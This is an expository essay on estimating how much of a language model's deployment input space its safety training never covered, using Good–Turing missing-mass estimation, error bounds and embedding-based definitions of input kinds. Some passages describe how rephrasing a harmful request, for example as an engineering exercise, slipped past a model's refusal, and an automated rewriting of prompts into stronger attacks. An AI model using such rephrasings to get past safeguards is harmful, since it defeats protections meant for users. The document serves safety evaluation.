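# Estimating how much of a language model's input space its safety training never covered

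## What is being estimated

Large language models are programs that continue text. Before releasing one, a company usually gives it safety training, which is fine-tuning that uses examples or rewards to teach the model to refuse or handle harmful requests. The training data are finite and users have no reason to stick to them, so some inputs will be of a kind that the data never included.

How often that happens is an old statistical question. Ecologists who have netted butterflies for a season face it when they ask how likely the next butterfly is to belong to a species they have not yet caught. The standard answer comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. The method carries over to language models fairly well, but only once it is clear what corresponds to the butterfly, the species and the net.

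### Tokens and safety data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, using a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabularies are large. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of six Arabic-centred models, gives a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for five of them. The smallest model has a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens to save memory on the user's device.

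Safety training commonly has two stages, supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's version in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. In the supervised stage, they attach the relevant part of the written safety policy to a prompt and have a reasoning model answer it. A separate judge model discards the unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt without the policy. In the reinforcement stage, the model writes its own answers, and each one gets a reward equal to its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, both between 0 and 1. A plainly unsafe answer scores 0 for safety, so it receives no reward however helpful it is. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports the same order of stages, with a mix of synthetic data and data from real use.

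The amount of safety data can be small. *Jais 3* lists five safety datasets totaling about 259,000 rows, which make up roughly 0.22% of the tokens in supervised fine-tuning. The largest, with 115,800 rows, comes from an earlier generation of the model. Another 79,300 rows, nearly a third of the total, teach the model its own name and maker and have little to do with harmful requests. A further set began with 1,761 prompts on religious and regional topics that an earlier model had answered unsafely or inaccurately. The developers generated twelve variants of each prompt, including both hostile rephrasings that the model should refuse and innocent questions on the same topic that it should answer.

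The proportion of safety data varies a good deal among other developers. In *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, 86,224 of the 2,253,916 supervised prompts for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a little under 4%, come from three safety collections. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from NVIDIA, lists 4,000 safety samples and 822,000 samples of conversational tool use.

### Why counting inputs does not work

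The obvious measure of coverage is the fraction of possible inputs that the safety data contain. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, which is between the two sizes above, there are 200,000^10, or about 10^53, different inputs exactly ten tokens long. If all 259,000 safety rows of *Jais 3* were distinct ten-token inputs, they would cover about one in 4 × 10^47 of them.

More training data would barely change the uncovered share. If a laboratory had trained on a billion new examples every second since the beginning of the universe, it would have used about 4 × 10^26 examples, and the uncovered share would still differ from 1 only in the twenty-seventh decimal place. Ten tokens is also only a short sentence, while all but the smallest of the *Jais 3* models accept inputs of 512,000 tokens.

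So almost every possible input is uncovered, and no amount of safety training can change that. Nearly all of those 10^53 strings are gibberish that no one will ever send, but a plain count gives each of them the same weight as a question about resetting a password. We can't use such a count to judge safety data, because it gives practically the same score to excellent data and to no data at all.

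### From counts to probabilities

A useful measure needs to weight each input by the probability that somebody sends it to the deployed model. These probabilities make up the deployment distribution. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) use this idea to distinguish testing AI systems from testing ordinary software. They write that software testers typically aim to cover a program's inputs and outputs uniformly, whereas testers of AI systems want to cover the way people will use the system after release.

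Nobody can write down the deployment distribution, but a laboratory can sample from it by logging the requests it receives. The log is the closest equivalent to the sample an ecologist collects with a net.

Weighting alone is not enough, because people rarely type the same long message twice. If every distinct string counts separately, the next long message is nearly always new. The ecologist checks whether a butterfly's species has been seen before, not whether that individual has. For a language model, the equivalent of a species is a kind, which is a class into which someone sorts inputs for counting. A kind could be "requests for another person's home address" or, more narrowly, "requests in Moroccan Arabic for another person's home address".

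Two definitions follow. Write p(k) for the probability that the next input is of kind k.

- The missing mass of a sample is the sum of p(k) over all kinds k that do not occur in that sample. It is the probability that the next input is of a kind absent from the sample.
- The uncovered mass is the sum of p(k) over all kinds k that do not occur in the safety training data. It is the probability that the next input in use is of a kind absent from those data.

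The missing mass is the classical quantity. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses it in a setting without kinds, where it is the probability that a new example does not appear in the training sample. Someone worried about safety training wants to know the uncovered mass. The two would be equal if the safety data were a random sample from the deployment distribution, sorted into the same kinds. The safety data are not a random sample, because developers write, translate and multiply prompts on purpose, often around failures they have already seen.

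### The choices that fix the answer

Neither quantity has a value until someone makes some decisions, and different decisions can move the answer almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

The estimate depends most on what counts as one kind. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, sorts harmful prompts into the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, an automatic classifier. If each category counted as one kind, a laboratory would need only one example per category to bring the uncovered mass of harmful requests to zero, whereas the uncovered mass would be close to 1 if every wording were a separate kind.

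Two prompts in Yuan and colleagues show that the fine distinctions can matter. Both ask for the same electrical details for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the one that opens by asking how to light the charge. The prompts are therefore one kind of input when sorted by topic but two kinds when sorted by how the model treats them.

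Li and colleagues face the same problem when they count kinds of failure instead of kinds of input, and they let the tester choose the rule. The rule may be a fixed list of categories, a measure of similarity, or a check on whether existing fixes would handle the new case. They do require that a familiar failure stay familiar as the record grows.

The estimate also depends on whose inputs are sampled. Arabic speakers and English speakers send different inputs, so the same safety data can have a low uncovered mass for one group and a high one for the other. The *Jais 3* developers translated a public English safety set into Arabic, and also had native speakers write harmful prompts, because translation does not produce some requests.

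The setting in which a model is used matters as much as the language. xAI gives Grok 4.20 a violation rate of 0.00 on its internal set of harmful chat requests and 0.30 on AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. These rates measure failures rather than coverage, but they illustrate why a figure from chat logs is weak evidence about a product in which the model acts on a user's behalf. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore requires that test inputs represent the deployment distribution before any inference is made from test to use.

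Under the simplest definition of "covered", a kind of input is covered if the training data contains at least one example of it. One example may not teach a model much, however. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) instead uses a threshold, counting a kind as supported only if the sample contains at least τ examples of it, where τ might be 5. Raising τ never lowers the probability that the next input falls outside the supported kinds.

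The estimate also depends on which prompts count as covered. A prompt can be written and never become a training example. When a single judge model first reviewed the responses in the religious and regional set of *Jais 3*, it approved only 38.9% of them, and the developers later required two judges to agree before a response entered training. Reinforcement learning can also generate new prompts during training, which an inventory of the supervised data would miss. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), also from NVIDIA, describes an automatic procedure that rewrites prompts into stronger attacks for this stage. Finally, *Jais 3* starts from another model, K2 Horizon, which had already been through its own post-training, so whoever makes the estimate has to decide whether anything K2 Horizon learned there counts as coverage.

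From here on, a kind of input is "covered" if the safety training data contain at least one example of it, unless a threshold is given.

### An invented log

A hypothetical example with invented numbers helps distinguish these quantities. Suppose a laboratory draws 1,000,000 requests at random from those its model receives, sorts them into kinds, and checks each kind against its safety training data.

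| The invented log | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 |
| Kinds that occur among them | 60,000 |
| Kinds that occur exactly once (singletons) | 12,000 |
| Kinds that occur exactly twice | 5,000 |
| Requests in kinds absent from the safety data | 31,000 |
| Singletons among those 31,000 requests | 9,000 |

The invented log is lopsided, as real collections of rare things tend to be. The remaining 43,000 kinds occur three times or more and account for 978,000 of the requests. Singletons make up a fifth of the kinds but only 1.2% of the requests.

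The uncovered mass, which is the chance that the next request is new to the safety data, is easy to estimate here. The requests are random draws from the deployment distribution, and 31,000 of the 1,000,000 belong to kinds that the safety data lack, so the estimate is 3.1%. The missing mass of the log, which is the chance that the next request is new to the log, is harder to estimate because the log has no examples of the kinds involved. The Good–Turing estimate, the number of singletons divided by the sample size, is 1.2%. A request can be new to one but not the other, since 3,000 of the singletons belong to kinds that the safety data contain.

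A real log could look very different. Ordinary traffic includes many requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. Laboratories have little reason to put such requests into safety data, so under a strict count they would all be uncovered.

### Share, probability and failure

People who say that safety training "covers only a tiny part of the input space" may mean any of three quantities. The first is the share of possible inputs that is uncovered, which is practically 100% for every model. The second is the probability that the next input is uncovered, which is 3.1% in the invented log. The third, which matters most, is the probability that the next input produces a failure, meaning a response that breaks the safety policy. The invented log can't be used to estimate this third quantity because it doesn't include the model's responses.

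People can still confuse shares with probabilities after sorting inputs into kinds. The invented log contains 60,000 kinds, and its 9,000 uncovered singletons account for 9,000 of them. The other 22,000 uncovered requests belong to kinds that occur at least twice, so they account for at most another 9,000 kinds (5,000 that occur twice and 4,000 that occur three times). Between 15% and 30% of the observed kinds are therefore uncovered, although only 3.1% of the requests are. A critic could correctly quote the larger figure, and the laboratory could correctly quote the smaller one.

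Showing that a model is unsafe on uncovered requests takes separate evidence. Pal and colleagues point out that overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on supported inputs and accuracy on the rest, and the same is true of failure rates. In the invented log, uncovered requests could add anywhere from 0 to 3.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, reaching 3.1 only if the model fails on all of them. A request for a bread recipe is harmless whether or not the safety data contain bread recipes, and a model may well refuse a new kind of harmful request because it resembles old ones.

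The model can also fail often on covered requests. If it handled every uncovered request safely but failed on one covered request in twenty, its failure rate would be about 4.8%, well above the uncovered mass.

There is good evidence that a model can still be unsafe on kinds of input its safety training covered. The attack procedure in *Nemotron 3 Super* rewrites prompts from the model's own supervised training data, tries the rewrites on a version of the model that has had only the supervised stage, and collects those that succeed often. If kinds are defined by topic, many of those rewrites presumably belong to kinds the model had already trained on.

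Whether an input fails can also vary from run to run, because a model usually picks each token partly at random. *Jais 3* reports that at the ordinary setting for this randomness, most safety prompts get the same verdict in every run, while a minority pass in some runs and fail in others. A prompt in that minority has a failure probability between 0 and 1, but a tester who tries it once sees only a pass or a fail.

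## The Good–Turing estimate and its error

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass in the invented log was 1.2%. It uses the number of kinds that occurred once to estimate the total probability of kinds that never occurred. The reason such a simple count is accurate isn't obvious, but it is fairly simple, and statisticians have worked out the size of the error in some detail.

### Codebreaking and the 1953 paper

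I. J. Good trained as a pure mathematician at Cambridge. During the Second World War he joined Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and began as Alan Turing's assistant on the German Naval Enigma cipher (Zabell, 2023, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*). In 1941 Turing suggested to him a formula for estimating the probabilities of words in text, including words not yet seen. Good published the method in *Biometrika* in 1953, under a title about species. He kept quiet about his wartime job until 1976. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) gives a short account of Turing's part in the wartime work.

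An older way to handle unseen species is to add one to every count. In an example from the linguist Geoffrey Sampson, 58 blackbirds among 1,000 sightings and 30 species give blackbirds a probability of (58 + 1)/(1,000 + 30), or 5.7%. He calls the method "a rotten way of approximating the true probabilities". Unlike the Good–Turing estimate, it also requires the total number of species, including the ones nobody has seen. If the invented log had missed 10,000 kinds, the method would put the missing mass at 0.9%, and if it had missed a million kinds, at 49%.

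### Leaving out one request at a time

A laboratory with a log of n requests wants to estimate the probability that request n + 1 will be of a new kind. It can imitate this situation by removing one request from the log and checking whether its kind occurs among the other n − 1. It then puts the request back and repeats the check for each of the others. The share of requests whose kind was absent from the rest of the log is a natural estimate of the missing mass.

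A removed request looks new only if it is a singleton, meaning that no other request in the log is of its kind. In the invented log, 12,000 of the 1,000,000 turns are singletons, so the estimate is 1.2%. *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives this derivation. The same method is known in machine learning as leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of its training.

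The argument doesn't depend on how many kinds exist or how common each one is, so software testers can use the same count to estimate how likely another random test is to do something new. It does require the requests to be independent draws from one distribution, so that each was equally likely to come last.

### Why the estimate runs slightly high

Each turn tests a log of n − 1 requests, which misses slightly more than the full log. The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a log of n − 1 requests, and slightly too high for the full log.

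The size of this bias takes a few lines of algebra. A kind with probability p(k) escapes n independent requests with probability (1 − p(k))^n, so the averages over many possible logs are:

- average missing mass = Σ p(k) (1 − p(k))^n
- average Good–Turing estimate = Σ p(k) (1 − p(k))^(n−1)

The second sum minus the first is Σ p(k)² (1 − p(k))^(n−1). No term in it is negative, so the bias can't be below zero. For the upper limit, rewrite the difference as

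(1/n) Σ p(k) · [n p(k) (1 − p(k))^(n−1)].

The term in square brackets is the probability that kind k occurs exactly once in n requests. It is at most 1, and the p(k) add up to 1, so the sum is at most 1 and the bias is at most 1/n.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives a toy example with four possible kinds, a, b, c and d, and the sample b, c, b. The missing mass is p(a) + p(d). Only c appears exactly once, so the estimate is 1/3. If all four kinds are equally likely, the missing mass is 1/2, and the estimate is too low. But over all possible samples of three, the estimate averages 36/64 and the missing mass averages 27/64. The bias is therefore 9/64, or about 0.14, well below the limit of 1/3.

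For a million requests the limit is one in a million, and the real bias of the invented log is probably much smaller. The sum in the rewritten formula is the average total probability of the kinds that occur exactly once. Good and Turing's method estimates the total probability of the kinds that occur r times as (r + 1) times the number of kinds that occur r + 1 times, divided by n. For r = 0 this is the familiar formula. For r = 1 it gives 2 × 5,000/1,000,000, or 1.0%, so the bias is about 1% of one in a million. The calculation also shows that singletons look more common than they are, since they make up 1.2% of the log but have an estimated total probability of only 1.0%.

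### How far off a single estimate can be

A small bias only means that the errors nearly cancel over many logs, and a laboratory has one log. McAllester and Ortiz (2003), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, proved limits on the random variation that hold for every distribution. Their results lead to the following bound, where γ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With probability at least 1 − γ, the missing mass and the Good–Turing estimate differ by at most

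1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/n).

The 1/n allows for the bias. The other term is the sum of two margins, one for variation in the estimate and one for variation in the missing mass. Swapping one request for another changes the number of singletons by at most two, so it moves the estimate by at most 2/n, and a standard inequality turns this into a margin of √2 · √(ln(4/γ)/n). The missing mass varies because it depends on which kinds of request appear in the log, and McAllester and Ortiz's inequalities limit that variation to √(ln(4/γ)/n). Adding the two margins gives a factor of 1 + √2, which is just under 2.42.

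For a 95% margin, γ is 0.05 and ln(4/γ) is 4.38. With a million requests, the bound is 0.51 percentage points, so the missing mass of the invented log lies between about 0.69% and 1.71%. At 99% confidence, the margin widens only to 0.59 points.

That margin depends only on the size of the log, so it is the same whether the log has no singletons or half a million. This generality makes the bound useful to mathematicians, who have used it to prove a theorem about hallucination in language models, but it also makes the margin wide.

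Rajaraman and colleagues measured the error differently, as the average squared difference between the estimate and the missing mass. For the least favourable distribution, this lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n when n is large. At a million requests, the square root of either figure is about 0.08 percentage points, less than a sixth of the 95% margin.

Much of the gap between 0.08 and 0.51 points exists because the first is a typical error and the second is a limit that at most one log in twenty exceeds. Some of it exists because the proof gives a looser limit than necessary. By Chebyshev's inequality, an error exceeds 4.5 times its typical size in at most about one case in twenty, so the 0.08-point figure from Rajaraman and colleagues gives a 95% margin of roughly 0.35 points. At 99% confidence, Chebyshev's inequality gives the larger margin, 0.79 points compared with 0.59 from the bound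 above.

Even 0.08 points is pessimistic for the invented log. The distribution behind the 0.608/n has about 1.17 equally likely kinds for every request in the sample. A million requests from it would contain about 426,000 singletons, and the invented log has 12,000. For any particular distribution, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the mean squared error is close to

(1/n) · [2N₂/n + (N₁/n)(1 − N₁/n)],

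where N₁ and N₂ are the average numbers of kinds that occur once and twice. With the log's own counts in place of the averages, the typical error is about 0.015 points. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the missing mass is then between 1.17% and 1.23%. I would trust this range more than the wide one as a description of the log, but it is an approximation and carries no guarantee.

### How many requests a tight guarantee takes

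A large service might plausibly receive a billion requests a day. At that scale, a missing mass of one in a million still means a thousand requests of new kinds every day, so a laboratory might want a margin of error that small. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making the margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many requests.

| Requests in the sample | 95% margin, any distribution | Typical error, worst distribution |
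|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.1 points | 0.79 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.51 points | 0.079 points |
| 100,000,000 | 0.051 points | 0.0079 points |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.0051 points | 0.00079 points |

Reducing the 95% margin to one in a million takes about 2.6 × 10^13 requests. A service that receives a billion requests a day would take 70 years to collect them, and the deployment distribution would almost certainly change in that time.

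A better formula can't remove the need for large samples. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that every estimator has a mean squared error of at least about 0.25/n for some distribution. They reduce the problem to estimating the bias of a coin. Suppose one kind of request makes up at least half of all requests, and the rest are spread evenly over so many other kinds that a sample almost never contains the same one twice. The missing mass is then almost exactly the probability of not getting the common kind. Estimating it is as hard as estimating how often a coin lands tails, which has a mean squared error of 0.25/n for a fair coin. Reducing the typical error to one in a million therefore takes at least 2.5 × 10^11 requests in the worst case.

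These limitations come from requiring a guarantee that holds for every distribution. In a favourable case, the estimate may be accurate long before anyone can prove it. Suppose a log of a billion requests contained 1,000 singletons and 500 kinds that occurred twice. The estimate would be one in a million, and the typical error, calculated with the formula for a particular distribution, would be about 4.5% of that.

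### Absolute and relative error

All the margins so far are absolute, in percentage points. For a missing mass near 1%, an error of 0.08 points matters little. If the missing mass is one in ten million, the same error is 8,000 times the missing mass, and an estimate of zero would fall within the margin. Anyone who cares about very rare inputs therefore wants a small relative error, meaning that the ratio of the estimate to the true value is close to 1.

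The absolute error is bounded for every distribution because no single request can change the estimate by more than 2/n. The relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the missing mass, has no such bound. The missing mass can be 1/n or less, and the estimate is too coarse to track values that small because it moves in steps of 1/n.

The problem appears in a geometric distribution where the most common kind of request has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. A log of a million requests will contain about 1.4 singletons on average, and roughly one log in five will contain none. In those logs the Good–Turing estimate is zero, even though infinitely many kinds are still missing.

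Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no other estimator can do better for every distribution. Their proof modifies the geometric example. One kind keeps half of the probability, and the rest is divided among pairs of kinds, which get 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Within each pair, one kind has a quarter of the pair's probability and the other has three quarters, and it is impossible to infer from earlier pairs which kind has the larger share.

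Suppose a log contains every kind up to and including the first member of some pair, and nothing after it. The missing kinds are the second member of that pair and all the later pairs, and those later pairs together are as probable as the pair itself. The missing mass is therefore either 1.75 or 1.25 times the pair's probability, depending on the hidden order. The same log can arise under either order, so an estimator must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be off by at least a sixth of the true missing mass in at least one case.

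With a larger log, the same difficulty arises at a later pair. Mossel and Ohannessian choose a series of growing sample sizes at which this situation always has a probability of at least 2 in 10,000. That is small, but they say they made no serious effort to improve their constants. Because the probability does not shrink toward zero along this series, no amount of data makes the relative error reliably small for every distribution.

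The theorem still allows estimators that assume something about the distribution. Mossel and Ohannessian show that learning is possible even with light tails if the distribution belongs to a suitable family with a few unknown parameters. An estimator can then estimate the parameters from the common kinds and use them to calculate the rest of the distribution. Its accuracy depends on how well the assumed family fits the actual distribution.

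### Why heavy tails help

The tail of a distribution consists of its rare kinds. In a heavy-tailed distribution, there are so many rare kinds that together they make up a noticeable share of the probability. The standard example is a power law, in which the number of kinds with probability at least x grows roughly like x^(−α) as x gets smaller, for some α between 0 and 1.

With such a tail, the number of singletons keeps growing as the log grows. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so it shrinks relative to the count as the count rises. For 12,000 singletons, the variation is about 110, or 0.9%. The typical error in the invented log, which also includes variation in the missing mass, is 0.015 percentage points, or about 1.2% of the estimate. With the geometric distribution, the number of singletons stays at a handful or fewer however long the log gets.

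According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), Ohannessian and Dahleh showed in 2012 that the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the missing mass converges to 1 for tails of roughly this power-law form and can fail to converge for others. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) extended the convergence result to some lighter tails, as long as they are heavier than geometric. Mossel and Ohannessian conclude that heavy tails are necessary and sufficient for estimating the probabilities of rare events.

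Ben-Hamou and colleagues also estimate α for power-law tails by dividing the number of singletons by the number of kinds observed. In the invented log this is 12,000/60,000, or 0.2. A power law with that α should have about 0.4 times as many kinds that occur twice as kinds that occur once, or 4,800. The log has 5,000, so its rare kinds look roughly consistent with a power law.

Such a check uses only the kinds of request that turned up, so it cannot directly test an assumption about the kinds that did not. Human requests plausibly have heavy tails, since word frequencies in ordinary text do. But the tail also depends on how someone sorts the requests. If the laboratory used only the 14 harm categories mentioned earlier, a million harmful requests would probably contain every category many times. With no singletons, the estimate would be zero, but the laboratory would have learned almost nothing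 about unfamiliar requests.

### What newer estimators gain

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, found an almost exact expression for the average missing mass. The first term is the average number of singletons divided by n, which is the average of the Good–Turing estimate. The second term subtracts the average number of kinds that occur twice divided by the number of possible pairs of requests, and later terms continue with alternating signs. The remainder shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

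In the invented log, the second term is 5,000 divided by about 5 × 10^11, or one in a hundred million, which matches the bias calculated above. Subtracting it changes the estimate from 1.2% to 1.199999%. Lee and Böhme found that removing the bias left the mean squared error about the same, because nearly all of the error is random variation.

Lee and Böhme had more success with a different idea. The average missing mass can be written as many formulas that are equal on average but vary by different amounts when calculated from the counts in a real sample. They wrote a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters candidate formulas and keeps the best, to look for the one with the smallest estimated error. In tests on six distributions with 200 kinds each, the mean squared error of the formulas it found averaged 74% of Good–Turing's with 100 observations, 77% with 200 and 84% with 400. A search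 took about seven minutes.

Cutting the mean squared error by a fifth cuts the typical error by only about a tenth. For the invented log, that would mean going from 0.015 points to 0.013 if the gain carried over from 200 kinds to 60,000, which it might not. The weakest result came from the most skewed distribution, a power law known as Zipf's, which a log of user requests is likely to resemble. With 100 observations from that distribution, the searched formulas averaged 103% of Good–Turing's error. The median was 85%, so a few bad runs raised the average, and with 400 observations the average fell to 88%. Lee and Böhme suspect that the search overfits because it scores each formula against an estimated distribution, which is least accurate when many kinds are unseen.

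*Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim against Good–Turing, but about a larger task, estimating the probability of every kind separately. The Good–Turing formula works badly for that task. If one kind occurred 5,000 times and no kind occurred 5,001 times, the formula would give that very common kind a probability of zero. Users have to smooth the counts first or use plain frequencies for common kinds, and the results depend on how they do it.

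Han and colleagues instead use a form of maximum likelihood. They find the spread of underlying probabilities that makes the observed counts most likely, then use it to estimate each kind's probability from its count. They compare the error with that of an ideal estimator that knows the full list of probabilities but not which kind has which. The excess error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/3), which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that the excess error of a standard modified version of Good–Turing can't shrink faster than about n^(−1/2). The logarithmic factor in their guarantee has an exponent of 14, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes, and the evidence that the method works in practice comes from their experiments.

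Those experiments mostly favour the new method. It did better than Good–Turing over a wide range of sample sizes on words from *Hamlet* and *The Fellowship of the Ring*, and on 162,254 surnames from the 2010 US census. On simulated Zipf distributions, Good–Turing did better with small samples but lost its advantage as the samples grew. None of these comparisons measures the missing mass alone. In Han and colleagues' setup, the method also requires the number of possible kinds, which nobody knows for user requests.

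## Deciding what counts as one kind of input

The estimate of 1.2% for the invented log depends on sorting its million requests into 60,000 kinds. Other ways of sorting the same requests give very different estimates. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| What counts as one kind in the invented log | Singletons | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each distinct string | 800,000 | 80% |
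| Each type of request | 12,000 | 1.2% |
| Each of twenty policy categories, one of them "harmless" | 0 | 0% |

These estimates are compatible because each measures what the log lacks under a different definition of a kind. Each has the same 95% margin of 0.51 points. Merging kinds can only lower the missing mass, because a request that is new after the merger was also new before it. By the same reasoning, splitting kinds can only raise it.

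The number of real prompts that count as new depends on how similar two prompts must be to count as the same kind. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's answers for reuse, and tests it on 500 prompts. None exactly repeated an earlier prompt, so all 500 were new when counted as distinct strings. When the system also accepted close matches in meaning, 194 matched an earlier prompt and 306 were new.

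There is no standard list of kinds of harmful requests either. *PsychoSafe* (2026) combines 54,109 potentially harmful prompts from public safety benchmarks. The benchmarks' categories of harm differ and partly overlap, so the paper first groups the category labels by meaning.

### A test for a division

Coverage is worth measuring because a model that has learned to handle one request may handle similar ones too. A good division into kinds therefore groups requests that the model handles alike. A laboratory can test a division by running the model on pairs of requests of the same kind and counting how often both responses get the same safety verdict. It needs to compare that rate with the rate for random pairs, which can already be high. If the model is safe on 99% of requests, two requests picked at random will get the same verdict about 98% of the time.

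Sorting inputs by topic alone can fail this test. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, found that the grammatical form of a harmful request affected whether 16 models refused it, and traced the effect to an imbalance in the training data.

Two useless divisions pass the test. One treats every string as its own kind, so nearly every input is new. The other has just two kinds, "requests the model handles safely" and "requests it fails on". Its missing mass drops to zero as soon as the log contains one of each, and nobody can sort a request without first running the model on it. A useful division must sort requests by their content alone and should be as coarse as the test allows. It may also need revising after the model is retrained, since the new model may treat requests differently that the old one treated alike.

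People can't sort a million requests by hand, but a language model can help. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, asked Llama 3 8B whether two texts meant the same thing, put them in one cluster if it answered yes, and applied the Good–Turing estimate to the clusters. They were sorting a model's repeated answers to a single question, so they had few texts to compare. A million requests form about 5 × 10^11 pairs, far too many for a language model to judge individually.

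### Measuring similarity with embeddings

Comparing embeddings takes less work. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A list of 384 numbers can be treated as a point in 384-dimensional space. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two points as measured from the origin. It is 1 when the points lie in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

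Matching questions by embedding similarity produces errors at any threshold. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) used 384-dimensional embeddings to match questions from Quora, where people had already marked which pairs were duplicates, and then re-ranked the candidate matches with a second model. At a similarity threshold of 0.70, about 10% of the matches were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.97 cut the error rate to 3%, but the system then found only about a fifth of the true duplicates.

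Cheema and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that embeddings can match texts with similar words but opposite meanings. This is a particular problem for safety because a request for help spotting a phishing email could easily end up close to a request for help writing one, and a model should treat them differently.

A clustering program can sort the points into kinds by grouping those that lie close together. *UCS* (Xin, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with embeddings taken from a model's internal activity. The program leaves outlying points ungrouped, so *UCS* treats each one as its own cluster, which makes it a singleton. If 3% of a log were outliers, this rule alone would add three percentage points to the Good–Turing estimate. The paper also mentions leaving outliers out of the counts, in which case they would add nothing.

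### Coverage within a distance

Two nearly identical requests can fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) avoids this problem by using distance instead of clusters. An input counts as covered if it lies within a distance r of at least one sample point. The missing mass is the probability that the next input lies farther than r from every sample point. Maurer's example is the chance that lightning will strike more than a kilometre from all previously observed strikes.

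The estimate is

(number of sample points with no other sample point within r) / n.

This is the leave-one-out method again, with distances in place of kinds. If requests of the same kind are at distance 0, requests of different kinds are at distance 1, and r is less than 1, the result is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate.

The bias again lies between 0 and 1/n. Each sample point may cover a region that no other sample point covers. These n regions don't overlap, so their total probability is at most 1, and removing a random point uncovers a region with probability at most 1/n on average.

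The method requires only a yes-or-no judgment of whether two inputs are close, and the judgment must not depend on their order. Any symmetric similarity measure will do, including cosine similarity. Checking every pair still takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 5 × 10^11 for the invented log, but comparing two lists of numbers is much faster than asking a language model to judge them.

### A distribution that defeats every estimator of the average

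A small bias doesn't guarantee that logs of the same size will lead to similar estimates. Maurer shows how much the estimates can differ in a space with very many dimensions. In one example, a hub has an enormous number of spokes, each pointing along its own dimension. The tip of every spoke is at distance 1 from the hub and about 1.41 from every other tip. If r is 1.2, a log that contains the hub covers everything. A log without it covers only the hub and the tips it contains, which are a negligible share of the total if there are enough spokes.

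Maurer makes the hub just common enough to appear in half of all logs of size n. For a log of a million requests, the hub's probability is about 7 in 10 million. The missing mass is then 0 in half of the logs and close to 1 in the other half, so it averages about 1/2. Without the hub, the missing mass would always be close to 1.

A log without the hub looks the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the average is 1/2 or 1. Maurer proves that every estimator of the average has a typical error of nearly 25 percentage points or more in at least one of the two cases. So when the number of dimensions is unlimited, no estimator of the average missing mass works for all distributions.

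The example doesn't support Maurer's conclusion that the missing mass of a particular sample can't be estimated in general either. If a log contains the hub, every point has a neighbour within r and the estimate is 0, which is correct. If the log lacks the hub, nearly every point is isolated and the estimate is close to 1, which is also about right.

A short calculation shows that this holds more generally. The mean squared difference between the estimate and the log's own missing mass expands into a few terms. One is at most 1/n, and each of the others is essentially the probability that two inputs both lie far from a sample of n − 2, n − 1 or n points. Adding a point to the sample changes these probabilities very little, because a given sample point has at most a 1/n chance of being the only one near a new input. The terms therefore nearly cancel, leaving a mean squared error of at most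 4/n for any distribution and any number of dimensions. With a million requests, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.2 percentage points, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a 95% margin of 0.9 percentage points.

A laboratory can estimate how much its own log misses, but the hub example shows the risk of applying that estimate to another log. A laboratory could find a missing mass of almost 0% in January and almost 100% in February, even though its users had not changed.

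### The packing number h

Maurer measures this danger with h, the largest number of sample points that fit inside one ball of radius r while lying more than r apart. If the inputs are sorted into separate kinds with no distances between them, h is 1. For points on a line, h is at most 2, for points on a plane at most 5, and in D dimensions at most 3^D. In the hub example, all the tips in the log fit inside one ball around the hub, so h is almost as large as the log.

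When h is small, both the estimate and the missing mass stay close to their averages. The variance of the estimate is at most 2(1 + h)/n, with h averaged over logs, and the limit for the missing mass is similar. For a million requests and an average h of 100, the standard deviation is at most about 1.4 percentage points for the estimate and 1.6 for the missing mass. If h averages 10,000, both limits rise to about 14 percentage points.

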